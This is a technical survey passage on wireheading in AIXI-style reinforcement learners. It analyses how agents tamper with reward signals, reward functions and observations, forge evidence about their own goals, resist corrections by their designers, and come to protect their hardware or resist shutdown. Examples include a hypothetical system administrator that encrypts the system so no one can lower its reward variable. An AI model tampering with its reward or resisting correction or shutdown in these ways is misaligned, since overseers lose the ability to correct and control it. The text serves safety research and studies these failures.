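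Textbook models often compute reward from the true state. Majha and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a model tampers with the reward signal or the reward function and has no incentive to corrupt its observations. It may still have a reason to improve them, since a robot rewarded for a clean room works better with a clean lens. But a real reward function has to use sensor data, which makes the two observation routes possible as well.

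An agent that overwrites only its reward signal can still see the world, but one that overwrites its observations loses that ability. Everitt and colleagues note that this makes observation tampering less attractive when the agent and the reward function share their observations, but not when their observations are separate. Giving the reward function its own camera therefore removes one of the agent's reasons not to feed it false observations.

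Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, add that corrupting the signal changes the reward only at the current step, while corrupting the function may have a lasting effect. An agent that can reach only the signal must therefore keep control of it. In their hypothetical example of this channel protection, an automated system administrator with fairly ordinary access to its own computer finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

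### The gridworld tests

To test the first four routes, Majha and colleagues extended the *AIXIjs* demonstration. The agent moves on a square grid with sides of 7 to 20 tiles, looking for a dispenser that gives a high reward with a fixed probability. It receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall. It starts out knowing the whole layout except the dispenser's position. The agent approximates AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates a sample of possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon.

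In the original demonstration, a blue tile on the grid rewrites the reward signal when the agent steps on it. In three new variants, the tile instead makes the reward function return its maximum in every state, replaces the observations with pictures of reward dispensers, or changes the observation function so that every location looks like a dispenser. The simulated agents used the tile in all four versions, though not on every run. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed it, but they wireheaded consistently once the horizon was long enough.

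The planner's limited horizon can explain the misses. If the agent moves one tile at a time, up, down or sideways, the farthest corner is 12 moves away on the smallest grid and 38 on the largest. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead can't account for the payoff from a tile 30 steps away, however large it is. The results show that a planner takes a huge reward once it is within its planning horizon. They are weaker evidence about tampering outside the experiment, because the experimenters built the shortcut into the grid, so the agent did not have to invent it. Majha and colleagues report no success rates by horizon, and they did not build a tile for either of the belief routes.

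Limited agents can also tamper more than an ideal agent would. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs, and some had an extra action that reset all three needs at once. Relief was worth at most 0.75 per episode, and each of 200 sampled layouts had a route that solved the task and earned more than that. The best policy presses the reset once or twice and still reaches the goal. The trained agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it. When each press subtracted 0.1 from the reward, they solved it in every run. An incentive analysis for an ideal agent would have predicted a little harmless tampering here, so the causal graphs are a poor guide to what a particular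 learner will do.

### When does an agent count as wirehead-vulnerable?

Majha and colleagues separate wireheading from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering anything. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles one spot to collect points and never finishes the race. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also uses "wireheading" only for interference with how rewards are computed or observed.

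Their formal definition compares a partially embedded agent with a dualistic one, whose actions directly affect only the state of the world. Any agent that is not dualistic is partially embedded. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if its set of policies differs from the dualistic agent's set in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one where neither set contains all possible policies. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never share a policy.

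The definition is hard to apply to AIXI itself. Majha and colleagues class AIXI as dualistic because it cannot influence its observations or rewards. But in Cohen's thought experiment, an unembedded agent raises its reward by holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera. If the paper counts as part of the world's state, the agent has wireheaded without being embedded. If it counts as part of the observation, the agent can influence its observations, so AIXI is not dualistic. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that drawing this boundary is a difficult modelling choice. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* avoids the problem by attributing some tampering to partial observation, which also affects agents outside their environment, and reserving embeddedness for cases such as setting the reward register directly.

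The phrase "every non-simple environment" causes a different problem. Suppose that in one environment the operators immediately detect any tampering and permanently cut the reward to zero. The embedded agent then works as honestly as the dualistic one, so the two sets of policies match. Because of that one environment, the agent doesn't count as wireheading under the definition, even if it would wirehead everywhere else.

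Majha and colleagues concede that the definition may also cover an agent that corrects its designers' mistakes, for example by changing its observation function to collect better data. They add that it is unclear how to tell vulnerable agents from strongly vulnerable ones. The list of six routes is more useful than the definition, although it omits the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

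Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter modelled an agent that can replace its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, or its utility function, which scores each history between 0 and 1. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of what the agent will be at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power to change itself by allowing any such change at any time.

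Everitt et al. give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper defines three ways to calculate the value of an action, and whether the agent submits the command depends on which one it uses.

A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then:

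$$Q^{\mathrm{he}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u^{+}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will stay in place:

$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

A realistic agent plans like Orseau and Ring's mortal agents, with its current utility function and its modified self's actions:

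$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\mathrm{re},\pi^{+}}(h')\,\big]$$

In these formulas, *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action and *h′* is the history one step later. The current utility function and policy are *u* and π, and the ones in place after the action are *u*⁺ and π⁺. *V* is the value of everything after the next step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the agent's beliefs about what it will observe.

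Suppose γ is 0.9, so a constant stream of utility is worth ten times its value per step. The agent earns 0.6 per step from playing good chess, as measured by its original utility function. It can install the "return 1" function while making its usual move, without losing any utility on that step. Afterwards it would have no reason to prefer one chess move to another, and its random play would earn 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

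| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.0 | 1 × 10 = 10.0 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 6.0 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.0 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6.0 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.5 | Refuses |

By the designers' standard, accepting is worth 1.5 for all three agents. The ignorant agent doesn't account for this because it expects to keep playing good chess after the rewrite. If the rewrite came with a bonus of 0.01, the agent would accept and lose three quarters of its chess value. AIXI plans the same way.

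The proofs generalise the example. A hedonistic agent always has an optimal policy that installs the "return 1" function at every step. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewrites of its policy, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts along its actual course of action is also optimal by its original utility function. Self-modification is therefore harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function.

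The result for realistic agents assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its code, so it does not cover the Simpleton Gambit. It also covers only changes that the agent makes itself.

The three agents also differ in what they protect. A hedonistic agent that has installed "return 1" may become a kind of survival agent that cares only about staying in operation, or it may not care whether it is shut down. Everitt et al. leave open the exact conditions for each outcome. A realistic agent resists changes to its utility function, including corrections by its designers.

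### When the goal is the reward itself

The chess agent refused the rewrite because its utility function assigned high utility to good chess. The utility function of a reinforcement learner such as AIXI returns only the latest reward. The program that computes the reward is outside that function, so a realistic agent can rewrite the program without changing its goal.

With the same numbers, suppose that the reward program gives an average of 0.6 per step for good chess and that the agent can edit it to give 1 for any move from the next step on. A realistic agent values the edit at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 and honest play at 6.0, so it makes the edit. Its successor will still maximise reward, so the edit doesn't conflict with the current agent's goal. Everitt et al. say in a footnote that their result does not cover an agent that alters the chess program to give reward without a win.

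In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter conclude that an agent of this kind will try to preserve its goal of maximising reward but not its reward function. Preserving that goal may make matters worse for the designers. If they try to make the agent care about chess instead, it has reason to resist, because an agent that cares about chess might repair the reward program.

Their remedy is to change what the agent adds up. Let γ be the discount as before, *r*ₖ the reward at step *k*, *h*ₖ the history up to step *k* and *R*ₜ the reward function that the agent has now, at step *t*:

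$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \sum_k \gamma^k R_t(h_k)$$

The agent evaluates an imagined future history with its present reward function, *R*ₜ. Rewriting the program is then worth only 1.5 again, because *R*ₜ assigns low reward to random chess. This removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal or the reward function, but not the incentive to tamper with observations, because the reward *R*ₜ assigns still depends on what the agent would observe.

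Even then, whether the agent protects its reward function depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds, where the designers want diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can have the mistake corrected by visiting a user, or it can step on tiles that flip the rewards. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and accounts for the effects of future changes to it avoids the user and gathers rocks. One that ignores those effects, like the ignorant agent, does not avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Ignoring these effects made the ignorant agent careless with its own code, but also makes it easy to correct. This assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores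 states of the world, not itself.

### Goals about a model of the world

Bill Hibbard proposed a way to close the observation routes in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first finds the single program *q* that best explains its history *h*, balancing the program's fit to the data against its length. The utility then depends on the internal states *z* of that program, which represent the state of the world behind the agent's observations:

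$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

The agent averages over its uncertainty about those states, so it scores well by knowing what they are and acting on that knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the idea with the example of people who want their dogs to be well and will therefore avoid delusions about how the dogs are.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can observe a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. If it observes the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to write its own observations, it learns nothing about the bit, because it knows the observations are false, and it averages 0.5. The agent therefore does not use the box.

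The agent's incentive not to delude itself depends on its need for information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. Deluding itself would then neither help nor harm the agent.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument and found a gap in it. They split the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the sensors do to the signal. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no reason to tamper, because changing the delusion doesn't change utility. But the reading on a tampered reward sensor is also part of the state of the world, and a utility function based on that reading encourages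 tampering as much as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Giving an agent a goal about the state of the world therefore doesn't prevent tampering by itself.

An agent that has to learn its goal can go wrong in a subtler way, by forging evidence about what the goal is. In an example from the same paper, a chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and forges a reward of 1, the only hypothesis that fits the evidence is that losing is good. The agent foresees that it will believe this, so it values the plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions whose predicted rewards match those implied by the agent's present beliefs about its goal. Losing is then worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Their proof covers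 a single action followed by a single reward.

An agent whose goal depends on its beliefs could also tamper with those beliefs or with the routine that updates them, which are the last two of Majha and colleagues' routes. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing the room is clean might find that belief in its memory and edit it, or replace the update routine with one that always outputs "clean". Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly would have any incentive to do this.

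Whether the robot edits its memory depends on which belief sets its reward. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the room is clean, and that cleaning would raise this to 95%. If its reward is whatever probability its memory holds later, editing the memory gives a reward of 1 and cleaning gives 0.95, so it edits. If it instead judges the future by its present model, it expects the edit to leave the room no cleaner. Editing is then worth 0.1 and cleaning 0.95, so it cleans.

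Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their graphs. An agent that uses its present model and ignores future changes to it has no incentive to influence the model, but an agent that takes those changes into account may want to preserve it. Both results assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second.

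These designs remove a reason for deliberate tampering, but an embedded agent's memory can also change by accident or because someone else alters it. Hibbard's proof that his agent keeps its utility function assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If a fault replaces the robot's update routine with one that always concludes "clean", the faulty routine becomes part of its present model. The robot then sees nothing left to clean, and if it plans realistically, it may try to prevent the fault from being repaired.

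## Would an embedded agent protect its own hardware?

An agent has a reason to guard something only if it can foresee losing it and expects less reward afterwards. AIXI can foresee losing its reward wire. If its reward drops when people handle the wire, the programs that predict the loss gain weight. An embedded agent's reward also depends on the computer that chooses its actions, the circuits that carry them out and the memory that holds its history. AIXI's formula gives it no comparable way to learn that these can break.

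### The anvil problem

According to the forum entry *Anvil Problem*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He said AIXI cannot conceive that an outside event could change how it computes.

AIXI's formula takes a "max" at every future step, so AIXI cannot represent damage to the way it chooses actions. Suppose an anvil crushes the computer at step 100. The formula still picks the best action for step 101 and passes it to each candidate program *q* as an input. A program can ignore that input and print a reward of 0 forever, so AIXI can represent a world in which nothing good follows the anvil. But no program can represent the anvil changing the input, because *q* computes only percepts. A program also cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI and show what happens when the copy breaks, because, as Wyeth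 and Hutter point out, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

AIXI therefore can't learn from small injuries either. Suppose heat flips a bit, and the computer outputs "right" when the correct calculation gives "left". The history now contains "right", followed by whatever reward "right" produces. AIXI judges its programs only by how well they predict percepts, so the wrong action doesn't count against any of them. However often this happens, AIXI keeps planning as if its next action will be the best one.

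Before an anvil falls on its hardware, AIXI's expectations about what will happen depend mostly on program lengths. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of AIXI, the critic argues that a program that fits the past and then adds permanent death is always longer than some program that fits the past and doesn't.

Suppose AIXI assigns probability 0.001 to a reward of 0 forever after the anvil drops, probability 0.002 to a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise expects no change. If it now earns 0.5 per step, dropping the anvil has an expected gain of 0.001 per remaining step and an expected loss of 0.0005, so AIXI drops it. If it earns 0.9, the expected gain is 0.0002 and the expected loss is 0.0009, so it doesn't. A wireheaded AIXI already earning 1 has nothing to gain, so it wouldn't drop the anvil either, contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction. But it would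 make little effort to stop someone else from dropping it. With 10,000 steps left, it would give up at most 10 units of reward to prevent this, compared with nearly 10,000 to stop someone from permanently cutting its reward wire.

The two probabilities are arbitrary, and AIXI's own are not much better founded because they depend on which universal Turing machine the theorist picks. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes unlucky choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

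### Making damage hurt

The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* proposes lowering the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and doing the same near volcanoes and other dangers. AIXI would then avoid damage without understanding it, much as a child avoids a hot stove.

The critic answers that some dangers give no warning. Designers can punish a robot for going near cliffs, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. Punishment also teaches AIXI only what its programmers consider deadly, so it learns nothing about threats they miss. And AIXI may notice that a hand moves towards the punishment button each time and conclude that cliffs are harmless when nobody is watching.

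Choosing the size of the punishment is also difficult. Suppose that AIXI earns 0.5 per step, has 10,000 steps left and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bottom of the cliff pays 1 per step forever. If it expects no harm from the fall, jumping raises its expected total reward by 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 units, so a brief punishment of 1 unit will not stop it. The critic concludes that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

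Reward seizure makes pain an even worse safeguard. Pain reaches the agent through the reward channel, so an agent that fixes the channel at 1 also switches off its pain. It remembers earlier punishments but knows that they no longer arrive. An agent that protected its body only because of pain would stop protecting it after seizing its reward.

### Heat, radiation and unintended actions

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Heating Up game to illustrate a more mundane failure than the anvil. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can take one with a simple action. It can also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very long computation to reverse a hash. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI would never recognize the danger, because it does not understand itself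 as something that hardware computes.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI with Hutter, thinks this is a poor example. Wyeth (2025) distinguishes two cases in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, thinking hard is one of its actions, and it will learn that this action destroys prizes the same way it learns anything else. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, although it can still learn to predict that it will heat up. An agent that evaluated AIXI's formula literally would be in the second case, because it does the same enormous calculation whether it ends up taking one prize or ten.

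In Wyeth's improved version, overheating damages the agent's hardware, and the agent takes actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to foresee this because, in Wyeth's words, "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them". Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case to Wyeth, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer.

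Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 0.7 per step by working somewhere safe, or work in a radioactive room where the right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Radiation makes half of its actions in the room wrong, so it averages only 0.5 per step there. But the robot has seen that right actions in the room always earn 1, and it plans to take only right actions next time, so it expects 1 per step and keeps going back. If the radiation had damaged the reward wire instead, the robot would have seen right actions earn too little and left.

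Practical learning algorithms differ on this point. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) builds on an earlier finding that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best action will follow, ignores interruptions, while Sarsa, which uses the action that actually follows, does not. The paper shows that one way of extending Sarsa to modified actions behaves like Q-learning and another does not. So knowing the broad type of learner isn't enough to predict whether it will adapt to faults in its own actions.

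### An agent that recomputes its own past

Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that does learn from such faults. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation-hardened electronics used in spacecraft. It ignores the actions in its record and works out, from the start, what it would have done given the percepts it received:

$$a^*_t = \pi\big(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and *e* stands for percepts. Hardened AIXI plans from the history of recomputed actions *a*\* and real percepts. If the robot's motors did something other than *a*\*, the agent sees a surprising percept and has to explain it as a feature of the world.

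The corruption function *f* describes the faults. It gives the probability that the body executes action *a′* when the agent has chosen *a*, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let μ(*e* ‖ *a′*) be the probability that the real world produces percepts *e* when the body executes actions *a′*. Combining the two gives an extended environment, which takes chosen actions as its input and contains the faults:

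$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},\, a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every sequence of actions that the body might have executed. The subscript 1:*t* means steps 1 to *t*, and <*i* means the steps before *i*.

By the equivalence theorem, hardened AIXI with faulty execution in the world μ receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI with perfect execution in the world μ_*f*. The two therefore earn the same expected reward. To prove the theorem, note that hardened AIXI chooses *a*\* at each step with certainty, whatever its body has executed, so the probability of each executed action is *f* evaluated at *a*\*. Multiplying these probabilities together and by μ, then summing over all executed sequences, gives the formula above with *a*\* in place of *a*. Ordinary AIXI, given the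 same percepts in μ_*f*, also chooses *a*\*, so the probabilities are equal.

An agent might have two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, but a crossed connection swaps its choice 90% of the time. In the extended environment, choosing left gives an average reward of 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1, and choosing right gives 0.9. Ordinary AIXI, with a record of executed actions, sees that left has always given 1 and right has always given 0, so it keeps choosing left and averages 0.1 per step. Hardened AIXI sees that it chose left and received 0. If its only candidates are a sound connection and the crossed one, that reward is enough to rule out the sound connection, so it switches to right and averages 0.9.

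The theorem shows that hardened AIXI does as well as AIXI in the extended environment. This result is strong when a computable *f* describes the faults, because AIXI's candidate environments then include μ_*f*. The theorem also assumes that the agent recomputes its past correctly and remembers its percepts accurately, and a damaged computer may do neither.

The argument that an embedded agent would also protect its hardware needs one more step, which is a conjecture. Suppose that engineers expose the agent to harmless, reversible tampering before they give it any power. It sees that magnets and heat alter what its body does, in line with the physics it has learned elsewhere. The shortest *f* that fits should then predict that crushing the computer would permanently stop it from carrying out the agent's choices. The computer would then matter to the agent just as the reward wire does. If the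 computer were crushed, a wireheaded agent with 10,000 steps left could lose nearly 10,000 units, whereas ordinary AIXI expected to lose 10.

*The Problem with AIXI* discusses training of this kind, in which a magnet held to a fuse slows the robot's arm. It objects that AIXI would still treat its decisions as separate from their physical causes, and might expect to act more freely after losing its clumsy body, as some people expect of the soul. Hardened AIXI can also consider that hypothesis. But an *f* in which partial damage hinders the agent and total damage frees it needs an extra rule. If that rule takes 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one without it.

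Hardening could also encourage resource gathering. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices. If it gained computing power, its earlier, cruder actions would differ from the ones it now recomputed, and it might treat the difference as corruption that more hardware would fix. This too is conjecture, and it depends on how the approximation works. Wyeth argues that an agent that predicts its own actions needs no such fix.

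### Death as missing probability

Hardened AIXI infers its own death from smaller injuries. Martin and colleagues instead find an estimate of the chance of death already in AIXI's beliefs. Some candidate programs print percepts for a while and then stop, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other one, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at this step, because an agent that receives no further percept never acts again.

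A reward maximiser provably treats death, meaning that its percepts stop arriving, exactly like a state that gives reward 0 forever. The 0 comes from summing rewards over percepts that never arrive, not from a design choice, and it stays the same when the designers change the other rewards.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left, gets a reward of 0.2 per step and can take an action that kills it at once. Living is worth 2 and death is worth 0, so the agent lives. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Living is worth −8 and death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the reward in the death state would also fall, from 0 to −1 per step. Death would then be worth −10, and the agent would still prefer −8. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids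 certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are negative.

Shifting the reward range therefore affects whether an agent tries to preserve itself, but lowering the range only partway can encourage the agent to seize its reward. Suppose an agent receives 0.6 per step for honest work on a scale from 0 to 1, and every reward is then lowered by 0.7. Honest work now yields −0.1 per step, death yields 0 and a wireheaded channel yields 0.3. The agent prefers death to honest work, but it prefers seizing its reward to both, and it has reason to guard its computer afterwards. A wireheaded agent gains nothing by staying alive only if the highest possible reward is 0 or less. Martin and colleagues suggest that a suicidal agent could serve as a tripwire, destroying itself once it became competent enough to do so, but they concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

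Even with ordinary rewards, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death can fall the longer it survives, even if the real risk stays the same. Suppose it gives equal weight to a world with a 10% chance of death at each step and to an otherwise identical safe world. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, and AIXI puts its risk of death at roughly one in 2,000 per step, although the true risk may still be one in ten. Martin and colleagues prove that in a risky world the estimate goes to zero along the path AIXI follows.

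A cut reward wire differs from death because AIXI survives to see the zero rewards and can learn from them. Since it can't learn from dying, surviving a danger makes it less willing to give up reward for protection against that danger. Its caution about risks it has never taken doesn't weaken. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, for example, it has no evidence that jumping is safe.

The missing probability may not represent a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program can stop producing output because it is stuck in a loop, and AIXI has to include such programs because no algorithm can identify them all. A suicidal AIXI might therefore seek situations in which its programs stop producing output, which need not be situations that destroy its computer.

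Their alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance, so that any continuation is possible and a cautious agent assumes the worst one. When the lowest reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death reading. Otherwise the choice of reading changes the values, as in their example of a "perilous" environment. Button 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always pressing button 1 is worth 1.

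| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always pressing 2 | Better button |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dead and earns 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Unknown, so assume the lowest reward, which is 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Ignore the programs that fall silent | 2 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the 2/3 and note that the cautious value is higher. The 4/3 and the 2 follow from their definitions. A cautious agent presses the button that may kill it because the worst reward it can imagine is still fairly good.

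Under the cautious treatment, the agent is no longer suicidal. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the lowest possible reward, so the imagined continuation gets worse too and the agent behaves as before. Wyeth and Hutter also generalise AIXI so that designers can assign a value directly to histories that end, which lets them set an agent's attitude to death more deliberately than by choosing a reward range. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance.

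### Memories that someone else has written

An agent with intact hardware can still act on false memories. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose code is fixed but whose memory the environment can rewrite. It first considers agents that assume their memory is accurate.

Such an agent can sometimes detect a forged history by the method that hardened AIXI uses. It works out what it would have done given the recorded observations, and if the recorded actions differ, the history is provably forged. But hardened AIXI would interpret the same mismatch as a fault in its body. An agent can't tell from the mismatch alone whether its action went wrong or someone altered the record.

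An environment can repeatedly alter an agent's memory without creating any mismatch between the actions the agent remembers and those it would have taken. In Orseau and Ring's construction, the environment lets the agent act for a number of steps, deletes the second half of them, changes the last remaining observation and repeats. With cycles of ten steps, an agent that has lived for 1,000 steps remembers about 500 and has undergone 100 alterations.

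A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing time, but Orseau and Ring argue that even with one, an environment can deceive a reward learner without limit. In some worlds the learner stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can compute what the learner would have done in an invented past. They argue less firmly that the knowledge-seeking agent can be fooled only finitely often, because nobody can predict its actions. Encrypting the memory helps only if the environment lets the agent write to it.

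In one of Orseau and Ring's environments, memory loss prevents every deterministic agent from getting any reward. The environment records the agent's second action, resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step, and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the recorded one. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it always gets 0. An agent that picks actions at random does better. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as 1/|*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of available actions, but their definition of the environment yields 1 − 1/|*A*|. Both formulas give 1/2 for two actions, but for three actions the definition gives 2/3 rather than 1/3.

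Operators who control a wireheading agent's memory can limit its reward. Suppose that they restore an old copy of its memory every 100 steps, and that the agent needs 20 steps to rediscover how to set its reward to 1. If it earns 0.5 per step while searching, it averages 0.9. If they restore the copy every 20 steps, it never receives the reward of 1. An agent that trusts its memory has no reason to resist, since it does not know about the resets. An agent that knew about them would gain 0.1 per step by stopping the 100-step resets, or about 1,000 units over 10,000 steps, so it would want to protect its memory as well as its reward channel.

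Orseau and Ring try to define an agent with that understanding. It knows only its present memory *m*, not the time or its own past actions, and has to judge which world would have produced *m*. For a world that ignores actions, they propose this probability:

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Each candidate world *q* has a prior weight *w*, and *q*ₜ is the memory it produces at step *t*. The discount γₜ makes later steps count for less, and Γ is the sum of the discounts. If γₜ is 2⁻ᵗ, a world that always produces the memory *m* keeps its full weight, while one that produces *m* only at step 10 keeps about a thousandth of it. Once actions matter, the agent has to reason about its past and future together, because each depends on the other. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over every action sequence the agent might have taken, and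 they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

### When protection reaches the body

A single comparison covers damage to the computer. Suppose that a shield costs the agent *c* units of reward and lowers its own estimate of the chance of losing its computer by δ. The agent has *N* steps left, earns *r* per step and counts *d* per step after the loss. The shield is worth having when

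$$\delta\,(r - d)\,N > c$$

Wireheading raises the reward per step, *r*, to its maximum, so a wireheaded agent has more reason to protect its body than an honest one. If the maximum is 1, and the agent has 10,000 steps left and counts death as 0, it will give up as much as 100 units of reward for a shield that prevents a 1% chance of destruction. This assumes the agent expects its rewards to end if its computer is crushed, which hardened AIXI plausibly learns from reversible tampering.

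The motive shrinks or vanishes when one of these quantities changes. Ordinary AIXI assigns only a 0.001 probability to the anvil doing any harm, so it will give up only 0.1 units of reward for the same shield. An agent that has survived 50 dangerous steps and now estimates the danger at 1/200 of its true size will give up about half a unit. If the maximum reward is 0, even a wireheaded agent will give up nothing if it counts death as 0, though a survival agent would still guard its code.

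Operators thus face a trade-off. An AIXI-like agent that doesn't understand its hardware may wreck it by accident, but it will also put up little resistance to being switched off. Teaching it that its computer can break prevents these accidents but gives it a reason to resist.

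## What does space-time embedded intelligence predict about reward?

Every embedded agent described so far has had some part protected from the world. The 2011 agents with rewritable code were run by an oracle, the agents whose memories could be forged had code that could not be changed, and hardened AIXI recomputes its past with a policy that nothing can alter. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes all of these protections. In its model, the world holds the agent's code and memory and also does the agent's computing.

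Orseau and Ring's final equation has a utility function instead of a reward. The function scores the history of some part of the world, and whether the best agent seizes a reward depends on which part it scores. The paper does not discuss reward tampering, so any prediction has to come from working through the equation.

### How the agent moves into the world

Orseau and Ring call their first stage space embedding. A single block of bits, π*ₜ*, holds the agent's code and memory at step *t*. An oracle outside the world still runs the code instantly. The code proposes a new block, π′*ₜ*, and the environment decides what the next block, π*ₜ*₊₁, will actually contain. The 2011 model already let the environment overwrite the code in this way, and now it can overwrite the memories too. The value of having block π*ₜ* after history *h* is

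$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h')\Big[\gamma_t\, u(h'\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\Big], \qquad h' = h\,\pi_t\,\pi'_t$$

The first sum averages over the code's possible proposals, since the code may choose at random. The second averages over the blocks that the environment might leave in place, using the probabilities given by ρ. The bracket adds the utility of the history so far, weighted by γ*ₜ*, to the value of everything that follows. As in the 2011 formula, there is no "max", because the contents of the later blocks determine what those blocks do.

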